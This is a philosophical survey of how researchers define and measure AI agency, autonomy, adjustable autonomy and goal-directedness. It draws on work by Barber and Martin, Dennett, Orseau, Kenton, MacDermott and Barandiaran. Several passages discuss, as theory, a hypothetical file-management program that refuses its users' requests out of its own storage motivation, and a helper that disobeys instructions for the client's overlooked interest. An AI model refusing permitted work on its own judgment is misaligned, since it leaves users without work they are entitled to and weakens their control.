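Luck and colleagues summarise a scale that Barber and Martin had proposed in 1999. An agent that decides alone has complete autonomy. An agent that shares a decision has less, in proportion to how many agents are involved. An agent with no part in the decision is "command driven" and has none. If everyone who takes part has an equal say, this gives

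autonomy = 1/n for each of n agents that decide together, and 0 for an agent that has no say.

Suppose three drones have to fly one at a time through a gap between two hills. If they decide the order together, each scores 1/3. If the dispatcher joins them as an equal, each of the four scores 1/4. If she then sets the order herself, she scores 1 and the drones score 0.

The formula assumes that an equal say means equal influence. Suppose the dispatcher and the three drones vote, and two of the drones always copy her. The third drone still scores 1/4, but it can never change the result.

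Anyone who wants an overall score also has to decide how much each goal matters. Suppose a drone scores 1 for its route, 1/4 for the order at the gap and 0 for its destination. Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give an overall score of 0.65. Swapping the weights for the route and the destination gives 0.25. Barber and Martin don't propose such weights, but they say that people who agree on the separate scores can then argue about the importance of each goal, which is the proper subject of the disagreement.

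### Adjustable autonomy

If autonomy has degrees, people can change it to suit the situation, which researchers call adjustable autonomy. The drone might fly unaided over open country and hand control to a human operator near an airport. Barber and Martin's version lets agents change, while running, who makes the decisions for a goal and who must carry them out. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats the level of autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so developers of current AI products can take a similar approach.

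Luck and colleagues compare adjustable autonomy to training an employee. At first the employer supervises the work and expects the employee to ask for help if problems arise. The employer supervises less as she comes to trust the employee.

The agent can also adjust its own autonomy. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe several levels of help. To illustrate them, suppose the pharmacy asks a human courier to take some tablets to a patient by the main road.

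- Literal help: he does exactly that.
- Overhelp: he also collects the patient's next prescription.
- Critical help: he delivers the tablets but takes a back road because of traffic.
- Critical overhelp: he takes the back road and collects the prescription.
- Hyper-critical help: he learns that the manufacturer has recalled the tablets, so he doesn't deliver them.

In hyper-critical help, the courier serves an interest that the pharmacy had overlooked, without following the instruction or fully achieving the result the pharmacy asked for. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the disputes that can follow "collaborative conflicts", because the courier's wish to help causes them. They set aside cases where the helper has competing goals.

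The main difficulty is knowing when to adjust an agent's autonomy. Luck and colleagues asked whether someone should monitor the agent's performance, and if so how often, or whether the agent should decide for itself when to seek help. In the early 2000s, they considered many of these issues open.

Neither option is easy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a failed landing costs £400. An operator charges £10 per landing and fails 1 per cent of the time, so her landings cost an average of £10 + (0.01 × £400) = £14. In clear weather, the drone also fails 1 per cent of the time, which costs an average of £4, so it should land by itself. In fog it fails 5 per cent of the time, which costs an average of £20, so it should hand over to her. Landing by itself and handing over cost the same when the drone's failure rate is 3.5 per cent.

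To use this rule, someone has to know the current failure rate. If an operator watches every landing to estimate it, the pharmacy has already paid for most of the time she would spend helping. If the drone estimates it, the fault that makes landing dangerous may also make its estimate wrong. A drone with a dirty camera might fail on 5 per cent of landings while estimating the rate at 1 per cent.

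In *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001) theorize that an agent adjusts its own autonomy when it has more or less confidence in itself or in the circumstances than its client does. In *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy*, Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022) designed an experiment around a robot that learns how far to trust its own ability to perceive and model its user. They wanted to show that this learning would keep users satisfied even as those abilities got worse. It addresses the dirty-camera problem directly, but the robot needs feedback that doesn't depend on the failing ability. The drone, for instance, could learn from the number of damaged parcels.

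### Whether depending on someone reduces autonomy

If autonomy is independence, an agent that depends more on others is less autonomous. Luck and colleagues reject this view, as their example of Michael's paper showed. They say an agent can even generate the goal of submitting to someone else's authority. People often do this when they defer to experts on subjects they know little about, and Luck and colleagues say an agent should do the same when this serves its interests.

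Suppose a walker hires a guide to take her over a mountain and promises to follow his instructions, and the guide decides every turn. She scores 0 for the route on Barber and Martin's scale. For Luck and colleagues, she is as autonomous as she was at home, because she generated the goal of following the guide.

Needing someone's help is different from letting them decide. The drone may need a person to change its battery, so it lacks social autonomy, but it can still score 1 for its route if that person never interferes. The walker could perhaps have managed the mountain alone, but she let the guide decide anyway. Dependence gives the other person control only if they can use it to make demands. If the depot refused to supply a battery unless the drone followed the river, the drone's need for power would affect its choice of route.

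Defining autonomy as independence doesn't imply that every new dependence reduces it overall. Castelfranchi and Falcone say that acting within a group limits an agent's autonomy but can also increase it by giving the agent powers and resources. A drone that joined a network of charging stations would depend on the network's owner, but it would no longer depend on a single depot and could choose from many more routes.

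Luck and colleagues are right that the walker's obedience differs from the drone's, but this is only partly because of her reason for hiring the guide. It is also because she can change her mind. A program might generate the goal of deferring to another program and, to carry it out, give that program permanent control over its list of goals. The first program would still have motivations, so the formal definition would still count it as autonomous, even though it could no longer act on them. The relational view describes this situation better, because the other program is in charge even though the first chose to put it there.

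D'Inverno and Luck treat dependence separately from autonomy. In *A Formal View of Social Dependence Networks* (d'Inverno and Luck, 1996), they add it to their framework so that agents can reason about the abilities and resources of others and negotiate for help. Their framework could describe the walker as both autonomous and dependent on her guide, without combining the two facts in one score.

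An engineer may reply that a yes-or-no notion of autonomy gives her nothing to measure or adjust. Luck and d'Inverno's classification doesn't help her decide how often an operator should take over a drone, because the drone is a server agent however often that happens. Barber and Martin prefer degrees of autonomy for much the same reason, because an absolute definition can't represent stronger and weaker intervention.

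Luck and colleagues largely accept this. They call independence a valuable practical approximation to autonomy because it can be measured by degrees. They also warn that autonomy in their own sense could be very dangerous in a tank or a missile, where an engineer would presumably want tight control over the machine.

The engineer's objection applies more to the yes-or-no classification than to the rest of the framework. She could adjust the strength of a motivation, such as the file-management program's helpfulness, and count how many requests the program accepts. Luck and colleagues suggest controlling autonomous agents this way, by designing motivations that guide their behaviour from within.

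Barber and Martin's scores can't replace the classification either, because a higher score doesn't mean that an agent is harder to redirect. The drone scores 1 for its route, and the walker scores 0 for hers. The dispatcher can still send the drone somewhere else by typing in a new address, but anyone who wants the walker to climb a different mountain will have to persuade her.

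## Agency as the best description of behaviour

Someone who knows which address the dispatcher typed into the delivery drone can predict where it will land, and that it will go round a crane in its path, without knowing anything about its motors or software. Some philosophers and AI researchers think a system is an agent if describing it in terms of goals predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. On this view, an agent doesn't have to serve anyone, as Luck and d'Inverno's agents do, or be free from others' control.

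### The intentional stance

The view goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and facts about what the thing is made of. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict it will act accordingly.

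People who play against a chess computer usually take the intentional stance. They can't follow its calculations, but they assume it knows the rules and wants to win, so they don't leave their queen undefended.

We can describe almost anything as an agent. Yoav Shoham, the computer scientist who introduced agent-oriented programming in 1990, used a light switch as an example. We could regard the switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to, and flicking it as our way of telling it what we want. This description is coherent and predicts the switch's behaviour perfectly. But Shoham thought we gain nothing from it, because we understand the switch well enough to have a simpler, mechanical description.

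A description in terms of goals therefore has to predict behaviour better than other descriptions do. Saying that a cup wants to hold tea doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from its shape, so the cup isn't an agent even while Anne is drinking from it. The riveting robot probably is one, because its goal helps us predict what it will do when a panel is in the wrong place. This test distinguishes the cup from the robot, which Luck and d'Inverno's definition couldn't do.

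One objection is that the standard depends on who is predicting. A being that could calculate the path of every molecule wouldn't need goals even to predict people. Dennett answered that such a being would miss a real pattern. Someone who wants to buy shares might telephone a broker, write a letter or visit in person. All three serve the same goal, but the molecular prediction covers only the one that happens.

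Another worry is that goals are just a useful fiction. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) replies that, if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of describing a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, because it makes behaviour the mark of agency. It adds that behaviour can mislead us about what is happening inside the system.

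### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that says what it will do in response to its inputs. They describe an agent by a goal, and assume that it usually chooses the best action for that goal. An observer starts with even odds between the two and then watches what the system does. If the agent model gave the observed actions probability A, and the device model gave them probability D, then

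probability that the system is an agent = A / (A + D).

Dennett's examples include a falling stone, a thermostat and a network from the Go program AlphaGo. Physics predicts the stone's path directly, whereas "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve's shape. The thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near this temperature". The AlphaGo network can play well just by reacting to each position. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short.

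Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device model covered the roughly 100 trillion rules that depend on what is in front of the triangle and which way it last moved. The agent model had only four goals, one for each balloon. The table gives each model's "surprise", minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the triangle's path. Lower is better, and a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

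| Path | Surprise, device model | Surprise, agent model | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon by a poor route | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

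The poor route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it was stronger evidence of agency than the direct route to a different balloon. The odds in favour of agency were about 98,000 to 1 for the poor route and 940 to 1 for the direct one. The poor route's balloon was hard to reach, so getting there at all was unlikely to be an accident. An agent can also change its goal, but the agent model has to allow for this. When the researchers used an agent model with a single fixed goal, the path that changed direction had a surprise of 92.1, and the device model described the path better.

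For the random path, the method gave a probability of 0.92 that the triangle was a device. But giving each direction a probability of one quarter would have produced a surprise of 138.6, lower than either model's. The device model described the path badly, though less badly than the other model, and the method has no third category for things that neither model describes well.

Whether a system is best described as an agent also depends on which mechanical rules the observer considers. If the device model includes every possible program, some of those programs will plan their actions towards a goal, so the agent description can be shorter than the device description by at most roughly the length of a planner. Slow programs can be penalised, but Orseau and colleagues point out that everything might then look like an agent, because the penalty applies to planning by devices and not to planning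 in the agent model. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty for complicated goals.

### Six moves on a grid

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how quickly the evidence builds up. A program makes six moves on a grid, all along the only shortest path to a certain cell. The mechanical model gives each move a probability of 0.25. The agent model has 20 equally likely target cells and gives the best move towards the target a probability of 0.9.

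- Mechanical model: 0.25⁶ ≈ 0.00024
- Agent model: at least 0.9⁶ / 20 ≈ 0.027
- Odds in favour of the agent model: at least 3.6⁶ / 20 ≈ 109 to 1

The agent model's probability could be higher because the same moves might also fit another target, such as a cell further along. The division by 20 is needed because the target was not named in advance. Counting only this target, the odds after three moves would be only about 2.3 to 1. With 2,000 possible targets, they would be about level even after six moves.

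The mechanical model in this example is weak. Suppose the path is a straight line, and a better mechanical model predicts that the program will usually repeat its last move. It assigns a probability of 0.25 to the first move and 0.9 to each of the other five, so the whole path has a probability of about 0.15, more than five times the agent model's 0.027. A path that winds around walls would be better evidence of a goal, because this rule would mispredict every turn.

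Suppose the program reaches the cell and then moves at random. If its goal was only to get there, the agent model makes no prediction about the later moves. It can assign each one a probability of 0.25, as the mechanical model does, so the odds stay at 109 to 1.

If the goal was to *be* in the cell, random moves count against it. Suppose that exactly one move is always best for staying in the cell or returning to it. The agent model gives that move 0.9 and each of the other three about 0.033. On average, one random move in four will be the best one. One best move and three others multiply the odds by

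3.6 × (0.0333 / 0.25)³ ≈ 0.0085,

which brings the odds for this goal down from 109 to 1 to about even. Four more moves like these would put the mechanical model more than 100 to 1 ahead. The odds would fall more slowly in Orseau and colleagues' version, which doesn't fix the error rate at 0.1 and can treat the program as a careless agent.

An observer who saw only the random moves would probably call the program a device from the start. Agency can therefore lapse in this view too, when the observer finds that a goal no longer predicts what the program does. In the café example, the waiter judges the cup instead by whether the customer still wants her tea.

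### Whether the system would act differently

A goal can fit a thing's behaviour by accident. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, imagine a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The goal of stopping the water fits everything the rock does, and they argue that a method that looks only at actual behaviour might call the rock an agent. But the rock would behave no differently if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

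By their definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares, and there is a 90 per cent chance that some cheese is on the right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses 75 per cent of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

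(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70.

If the mouse chooses left, its chance is 0.30. If the experimenters then change the ice so that the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change should choose left. If it does, it was choosing right because of the likely outcome.

The same kind of experiment can distinguish a goal from a subgoal. Suppose getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese, but if it keeps adjusting, it cared about the position for its own sake.

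Kenton and colleagues turned these experiments into an algorithm that changes how each part of a system works, one part at a time, and records what else changes. They proved that it correctly identifies the agents' decisions and goals under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that experimenters can make whatever changes the algorithm needs in a way the agents can respond to. These assumptions are strong, and Kenton and colleagues worked through their examples on paper instead of experimenting on running systems.

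By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because if someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs that learn by trial and error and then stop learning. The training process counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally doesn't.

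The clean-up program that compresses old files would also fail the test. If compression started to make files larger, the program would keep following its rule and fill the disk further. Its administrator would presumably notice and rewrite it.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test has a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure goal-directedness by degree. On their measure, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its choices by supposing that it is trying to achieve that outcome.

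Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The researchers construct a range of models of a mouse whose choices depend on the cheese. At one end it always runs away from the cheese, in the middle it chooses at random, and at the other end it always goes towards the cheese. Each model is as random as it can be for its level of success, so that it assumes nothing else about the mouse. They find the model that best predicts the real mouse, in this case the one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and compare it with tossing a coin:

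score = (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that chose at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from it would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a negative sign could mark such cases.

They proved that the score is never negative, that it doesn't depend on the units used to measure success, and that it is zero for anything the system can't affect. They also proved that if a system can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for that state as for the outcome. If the drone can affect a patient's health only through where it leaves her tablets, it will score at least as high for the tablets' location as for her health. This helps researchers who can't wait to see the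 final outcome, but it means they can't tell from a high score which is the goal and which is the subgoal.

Their experiments used a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the program towards it. In one experiment, they made the program act at random more and more often. Its score for the grid's official goal was 2.4 when the setting for random action was 10 per cent, 0.20 at 50 per cent and almost zero at 90 per cent.

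In the other experiment, the researchers made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to a strip of squares. A program that acted optimally first scored 37.8 for the goal they had set, but only 16.8 to 21.4 with the longer strips, because more ways of acting would have succeeded. When the researchers searched for the goal that best predicted the program's behaviour, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35. The program always headed for the nearest part of the strip, so a narrower goal described its behaviour better than the one they had set.

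The measure can also overstate goal-directedness, because any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Researchers avoid this by scoring the system against outcomes in the world instead of its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that it wouldn't be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces.

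### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

Researchers have to choose which outcomes to measure, and their choice affects what they find. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each condition requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle:

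- A person may be using a stick. We can draw the boundary around the person alone or around both.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in our model of it.
- A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C fits the goal of doing so, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some principle to rule out meaningless goals.
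- A program may always give the same response to the same input. It adapts if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if its rule for choosing outputs has to change.

Abel and colleagues call these choices a reference frame and conclude that something can be an agent only relative to one. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

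The examples show that people have to make choices, but not that every choice is equally good. A frame in which the rock has goals doesn't help anyone predict what the rock will do. Motion is also relative to a frame, so a passenger can be still relative to the train and moving relative to the track. But physicists know how to convert one description into the other, and there is no such rule yet for agency. Abel and colleagues suggest that we could choose frames by how well they predict or explain, which would be a return to Dennett's approach.

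*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) similarly concludes that measures of goal-directedness show how well a formal model fits a system, and aren't objective. One reason it gives is that similar goals are hard to tell apart. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Experimenters could swap the cheese for another piece or for bread, but there will always be more precise goals to test. Other examples in the paper include two mice whose best moves depend on each other, which can make goal-directedness impractical to calculate.

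These are good reasons to be cautious about the exact goal a method identifies, but weaker reasons to doubt that the mouse has any goal, since all the candidate goals would predict its path to the cheese better than chance.

### What prediction reveals about ownership

A goal can predict a system's behaviour very well without being the system's own. In Orseau and colleagues' grid, the experimenters could steer the triangle along any path. If one of them steers it straight to the balloon, the method still gives odds of 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent, although the goal is the experimenter's. The drone's destination predicts its flight just as well, although the dispatcher chose it.

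A defender of the view can reply that the observer hasn't considered enough circumstances. If the dispatcher types in a new address, "it wants to reach 14 Mill Lane" no longer predicts the behaviour, but "it goes wherever the dispatcher sends it" still does. The better description mentions the dispatcher, so it shows who controls the goal. MacDermott and colleagues allow for this by saying that, for agents that take instructions, the measure should include the instruction as well as the outcome.

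The reply also works for the file-management program that sometimes refuses its users' requests. If we assumed that the program does what its users ask, we would predict its behaviour badly when the disk is nearly full. We would do better by including its motivation to free up storage, which an observer could discover by filling and emptying the disk. If a goal is an agent's own when nobody else can simply replace it, then we can learn a good deal about which goals are an agent's own by predicting its behaviour.

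Kenton and colleagues' algorithm works less well when one agent fully shares another's goal. When they applied it to a robot that helps a person and has exactly the same goal, it wrongly assigned all the decisions to a single agent. They hope to fix this, but a method that distinguished the two still wouldn't show which of them had the goal first.

The origin of a goal raises a deeper problem for this view. Suppose two clean-up programs both keep a disk clear, respond identically to every change anyone could make, and resist every attempt to redirect them. An engineer wrote the goal into one, and the other developed it while learning to do something else. We would predict the same future behaviour from both. A defender of this view can therefore say that both programs have the goal in the same sense. This is reasonable if ownership is a matter of control, but it won't convince someone who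 thinks the engineer's role makes a difference.

An observer could look for the difference by studying how each program was created, as Kenton and colleagues do with the thermostat. If the engineer would have written a different program for a different disk, then she and the program together meet Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent. But this doesn't establish whether the goal belongs to her, the program or both.

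## Whether a built system's goals can be its own

The two clean-up programs differ only in where their goal came from. Some researchers think this difference matters because they hold that a goal is a system's own only if it arises from the system itself. They disagree about what that requires, and some would deny that either program's goal is its own.

### Automatic and autonomous systems

*Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents* argues that people in AI and robotics use "autonomy" too loosely. In biology, philosophy, ethics and law, the word is about making one's own laws, but roboticists use it for various things that already have more precise names. Tollon contrasts a moral sense of the word with the engineering sense, which is just the ability to act without substantial human control.

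The AI researcher Luc Steels drew on biology to define autonomy in *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?* (1995). As Luck and d'Inverno summarise his view, an automatic system works by itself under laws that someone else gave it. To be autonomous, it must also be able to form its own laws of behaviour and adapt them while it operates. By this standard, most robots and traditional AI systems are only automatic, because their designers still control them.

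An ordinary thermostat is automatic, since it follows a rule that the manufacturer wired in. Suppose a newer model records when people get up and learns to start the boiler at 6.40 on weekdays. Nobody wrote that rule, so the thermostat has formed and adapted its behaviour while operating. But it keeps or discards rules by a standard that the manufacturer chose, perhaps comfort per unit of gas. Whether the thermostat is autonomous depends on whether autonomy requires a system to form that standard too.

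Steels also suggests a standard that no designer has to supply, because he relates intelligence to whether a system's behaviour helps maintain the system. Some of a bacterium's movements keep it alive and others kill it, whether or not anyone takes an interest in bacteria.

### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde built a definition of agency on this idea in *Defining Agency* (2009). They belong to the enactive tradition, which explains cognition through a body's activity in the world instead of through computation. They start from a description they hope nobody will dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. They derive three conditions from this description.

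An agent must be an *individual* that marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp, a pen and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. A cell produces and repairs its own membrane, so it has a boundary whether or not anyone observes it. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent's individuality can't depend on an observer, because the observer is also an agent and would need a second observer to pick it out, and so on without end.

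This resembles Luck and d'Inverno's regress argument and has a similar limit. It shows at most that *some* individuals don't need an observer, not that every agent must be one of them.

The second condition is *interactional asymmetry*, which means that the system must be the source of what it does. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it follow almost the same path, but only the diver acts. Barandiaran and colleagues consider saying that an agent supplies the energy for its actions, but a gliding bird supplies very little. They also consider measuring statistically which side influences the other, but gravity dominates both the dive and the fall. Instead, they require only that the agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. In their notation, S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the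 set of conditions on their interaction:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q.

The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike. The third adds an asymmetry, because during some period T the system's own state changes some of the conditions. The diver does this when she jumps, and after that gravity moves her.

The third condition is *normativity*. The agent must regulate its behaviour by a norm that comes from within it, and it must be able to fail. Planets don't meet this condition because they can't fail to follow the laws of nature. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease start in her own body, but no norm of hers regulates them, so they aren't actions. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth satisfies a norm of the kitten's, but the kitten isn't the source of the activity.

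Under the full definition, an agent is a network of processes that adjusts its dealings with its environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. Each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The network also needs certain conditions in its environment to keep going. What is good or bad for the network depends on what would keep it going, and this is where its norms come from.

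In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) asks how an agent differs from a candle flame, which in a sense maintains itself by melting the wax that feeds it. One answer she discusses, from Di Paolo, is that an agent can also improve its situation when conditions worsen, whereas a flame does nothing to protect itself from a draught.

### A bacterium, a thermostat and a charging robot

Barandiaran and colleagues classify a bacterium that swims towards food as an agent. Their conditions for agency can also be applied to a thermostat and to a robot that drives to a charging point when its battery runs low.

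| Condition | Bacterium | Thermostat | Charging robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Yes, it produces and repairs itself | No, the manufacturer decided what belongs to it | Doubtful, because its activities support each other but its parts don't |
| Asymmetry | Yes, it changes how its flagella rotate | Arguably, since it switches the heating on and off | Yes, it drives to the charging point |
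| Norms of its own | Yes, it dies if it fails | No, a cold room does it no harm | Doubtful, because it stops if it fails but doesn't fall apart |

The thermostat's goal is not its own because its survival does not depend on the room's temperature. If 15°C is too cold, it is too cold for the people in the room. Barandiaran (2025) writes in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that goals take the place of equilibria in agents. The thermostat only brings the room to an equilibrium that its owner prefers.

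The robot is harder to classify. It can't move without a charged battery, and the battery won't stay charged unless the robot moves to the charging point. Its sensors also run on the battery and help it find the charging point. Each of these activities would eventually stop without the others, which is close to what the definition requires. Barandiaran and colleagues don't insist that the network be biological. They allow for networks of habits or of patterns of brain activity.

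A starved bacterium falls apart, but a robot with a flat battery can sit in a cupboard for a year and work again as soon as someone charges it. The robot's activities do nothing to repair the motors and wiring they depend on, and an engineer probably fixed the battery level at which it turns back to recharge. Barandiaran and colleagues treat a part that regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the rest of the system, as an outside constraint. The robot therefore probably fails their test, though it comes closer than the thermostat does.

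A built system can still be an agent on this view, though most of the things that engineers build don't qualify. Barandiaran and colleagues think that even very simple artificial cells could meet their conditions, so a cell that chemists build in a laboratory could have norms of its own. Tomczyk says that the designers of today's artificial systems decide where those systems begin and end. If anyone creates an artificial agent of this kind, she expects it to work just like a living organism without being alive in the biological sense.

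### The designer-origin objection

Luck and d'Inverno accept Steels's point that an autonomous system is independent of its designer, and say that it needs motivations for this. But in their framework an agent's range of motivations is innate, and the designer of an artificial agent decides what that range includes. A critic can therefore argue:

1. An autonomous agent's generated goals come from its motivations.
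2. If the agent is artificial, its designer chose those motivations.
3. If someone chose the source of an agent's goals, the goals belong to that person and not to the agent.
4. So an artificial agent's generated goals belong to its designer.

Step 3 is the one to examine. "Belong" could mean that the designer has the goals herself, but often she doesn't. The designer of the file-management program might want a folder indexed when the program's goal is to archive it. She might have retired years ago, or never have heard of the files.

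"Belong" could instead mean that the designer's choices explain the goals. They do, but this shows that the goals aren't the system's own only if a goal with an outside explanation can't be one's own. By that standard, people would have no goals of their own either, because evolution gave them drives such as hunger and curiosity, which parents and teachers then shaped.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, draw the parallel directly. They write that every autonomous system starts with goals from its designer, "whether this is a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature".

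The parallel may break at the word "metaphorically", because evolution has no purposes and so can't own anybody's goals, whereas an engineer can. But parents often have a purpose in how they raise a child. A doctor may encourage his daughter's interest in medicine from the age of five because he hopes she will take over his practice. If she becomes a doctor and enjoys it, we don't usually say that curing her patients is really her father's goal.

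Perhaps this is because the daughter already had likes and dislikes, and could have resisted. An engineer who builds a robot starts with nothing that could resist her. This is a better reason to doubt the parallel, though it isn't decisive. If parents could choose an embryo for its tendency to be curious, they would be choosing a drive before there was anyone to object, but it would be odd to say that the questions their child asked thirty years later were the parents' questions.

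The engineer may also be able to change the robot's motivations whenever she likes, which no parent can do. This matters a great deal to anyone who thinks that ownership depends on control. But her ability to change the motivations depends on her current access to the robot, not on where they came from. If she lost the password, she would lose that ability, but the origin of the motivations would be the same.

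The enactive view offers a different reason. A person's hunger helps keep her alive, and she is the one who suffers if she ignores it, whereas the factory robot's "hunger" keeps it available for the factory. On this view, the robot's hunger is not comparable to a person's, but an artificial cell's would be, even if chemists had chosen every molecule.

The objection is too strong, because step 3 would also imply that the doctor's daughter's goals are not her own. It works better as a challenge to explain what motivations need, besides being inside the system, to count as the system's own.

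### Ownership by endorsement

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave one answer in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He imagines two drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants to be free of his desire for the drug, and when he gives in he feels that it has overpowered him. The willing addict is happy with his desire and wants to keep it. Both desires may have the same chemical cause, but the two men differ in their higher-order attitudes, meaning their attitudes to their own desires.

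If owning a desire depends on endorsing it, the desire's origin doesn't determine whose it is. The doctor's daughter owns her ambition if she is glad to have it, whatever her father intended. A robot could likewise own motivations its designer chose if it endorsed them.

An engineer can easily write something that looks like endorsement into a program. The file-management program could check once a week how many requests its storage motivation had led it to refuse, and lower the motivation's strength if there were more than ten. We could say that the program endorses the motivation when it passes this check, but the engineer wrote the check too, and chose the number ten.

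This is a version of the manipulation objection. Suppose that a neuroscientist secretly gives a sleeping woman an overwhelming desire to collect stamps and makes her approve of it wholeheartedly. She then meets Frankfurt's condition as well as any lifelong collector does, yet many people would say that the desire is the neuroscientist's doing and not really hers. Frankfurt accepted that the desire would be hers, because he held that a desire is someone's own if she identifies with it, however she came to do so.

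A software engineer can give a program every attitude it has, including its attitudes to its own attitudes, just as the neuroscientist gave the stamp collector her desire. So if someone thinks that the stamp collector's desire isn't hers, the program's endorsement of its goals won't convince them that the goals are its own, because they can doubt the endorsement for the same reason. But anyone who agrees with Frankfurt that the desire is hers has no reason to worry about the engineer's role.

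Critics also ask why a higher-order attitude should have special authority. If a desire needs approval before it is someone's own, the approval might need approval too. The file-management program, for example, doesn't check whether ten is a sensible number.

Frankfurt was describing persons, and his standard would be too demanding for agents in general. A cat stalking a bird presumably has no opinion about its desire to catch the bird, but the goal doesn't belong to anyone else. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that philosophers usually start from human intentional action, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. Failing Frankfurt's test might show only that a program isn't a person.

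### Ownership by history

People who object to the stamp collector's desire probably object to its history. The desire has nothing to do with her past, whereas a lifelong collector's may have started with her grandmother's letters. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil base their account of agency on this kind of difference. By autonomy they mean authenticity, and they borrow a description of authentic actions as "not the product of external manipulative or distorting influences". They consider the ability to keep going without help too weak for their purpose. They also set aside the Kantian idea of governing oneself by rules of one's own, because they think it requires consciousness.

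They propose a threshold that separates agents from everything else. An agent is a system that things can be "up to". It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off a table, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent always depends on three factors:

- its accessible history, which is what this particular system has learned and achieved;
- its adaptive repertoire, which is the set of ways in which it can interact with its environment, including new ways that it learns;
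- its external environment.

The agent's actions and goals must in turn change these factors. The cat learns that a falling glass brings its owner running, which affects what it does the next time it sees a glass. Someone who knows cats can predict the range of things a cat might do, but they would need to know this cat's history to predict its behavior more closely.

An agent starts with the goals its designer or evolution gave it, but it must be able to develop more. A capuchin monkey, for example, is born with the goal of finding food. It learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and may then try this on objects it has never seen another monkey open.

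This account differs from the enactive one on the bacterium, which Barandiaran and colleagues consider a model agent because its behaviour serves its own survival. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that single-celled organisms regulate themselves but aren't authentic, since their reactions seem to depend entirely on what kind of organism they are and not on their individual histories. Their view better explains why two people with the same inborn drives have different goals, while the enactive view better explains why anything matters to either of them.

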